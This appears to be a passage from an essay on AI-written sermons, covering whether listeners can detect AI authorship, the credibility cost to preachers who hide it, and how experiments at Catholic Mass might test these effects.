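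Listeners may not be able to tell from the text that AI wrote a sermon. Joshua Franklin, a New York rabbi, preached a sermon written by ChatGPT, then told his congregation only that someone else had written it and asked them to guess who. They named Jonathan Sacks, one of the best-known Jewish preachers of recent decades, according to Christianity Today (2023). Braden Molhoek, who teaches science and religion in California, told Salon that the average person could identify AI authorship about half the time in texts longer than an abstract, which would be no better than chance if half the texts were by AI.

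Listeners who enjoy a homily may be especially unlikely to suspect that AI wrote it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love an AI-generated work of art tend to think that a human made it. In one part of the research, 230 people rated unlabelled poems, half of them by ChatGPT, and said after each rating whether they thought a human had written the poem. If churchgoers behave similarly, they will attribute the good AI homilies to the priest and some of his own dull ones to AI. The friend of Louis Cameli who suspected that AI had written a homily may have been right, but his impression is weak evidence.

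A priest who doesn't disclose that AI wrote his sermon also takes a risk. *The illusion of empathy* suggests that a message people found sincere can lose much of its value once they learn its source. Julian DeShazier, a pastor in Chicago, told Salon that when he preaches about a war or about students' troubles, he is "owning" the anger he expresses. If a congregation later learns that a chatbot chose the anger, it has reason to wonder what else the preacher did not mean. Its original good reaction would then mainly show that listeners had believed the words were the preacher's own.

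### Catholics at Mass

None of the experiments took place at a Catholic Mass, where the effect could be smaller or larger than in the temples. Catholics also come to Mass for Communion, so a poor homily may harm a parish less than a poor sermon harms a church where preaching is the main event. But many Catholics regard a priest's celibacy and ordination as signs that he has given his life to God, and that could make the effect larger. In Kyoto, giving fell most sharply after the robot's sermon among the people who found human preachers most credible.

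Researchers could test Leo's remark more directly by asking the same priests to preach some homilies they wrote themselves and some drafted by AI, and telling the congregation the source of half of each kind. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of being told its source. Researchers could also follow parishioners for months instead of minutes. However, the undisclosed AI homilies would deceive people at Mass, so a bishop would have good reason to refuse permission.

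Even a perfect experiment of this kind could test only what parishioners want and notice. If they knew about the AI drafts and trusted their priest just as much, Leo's remark that people want to see their priest's faith would look doubtful, unless they saw that faith in the rest of his life. The experiment could not test Leo's theological claim, because donations and questionnaires measure only what people think of a preacher. They cannot show whether he believes, and Jean Meslier, the unbelieving priest of Étrépigny, might well have scored highly for credibility. They also cannot show whether God has given anyone faith.

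For the same reason, an AI sermon that moved a whole church to tears would not refute Leo's claim. The dull avatars at Fürth did not prove it either, since plenty of priests with deep faith preach dull homilies.
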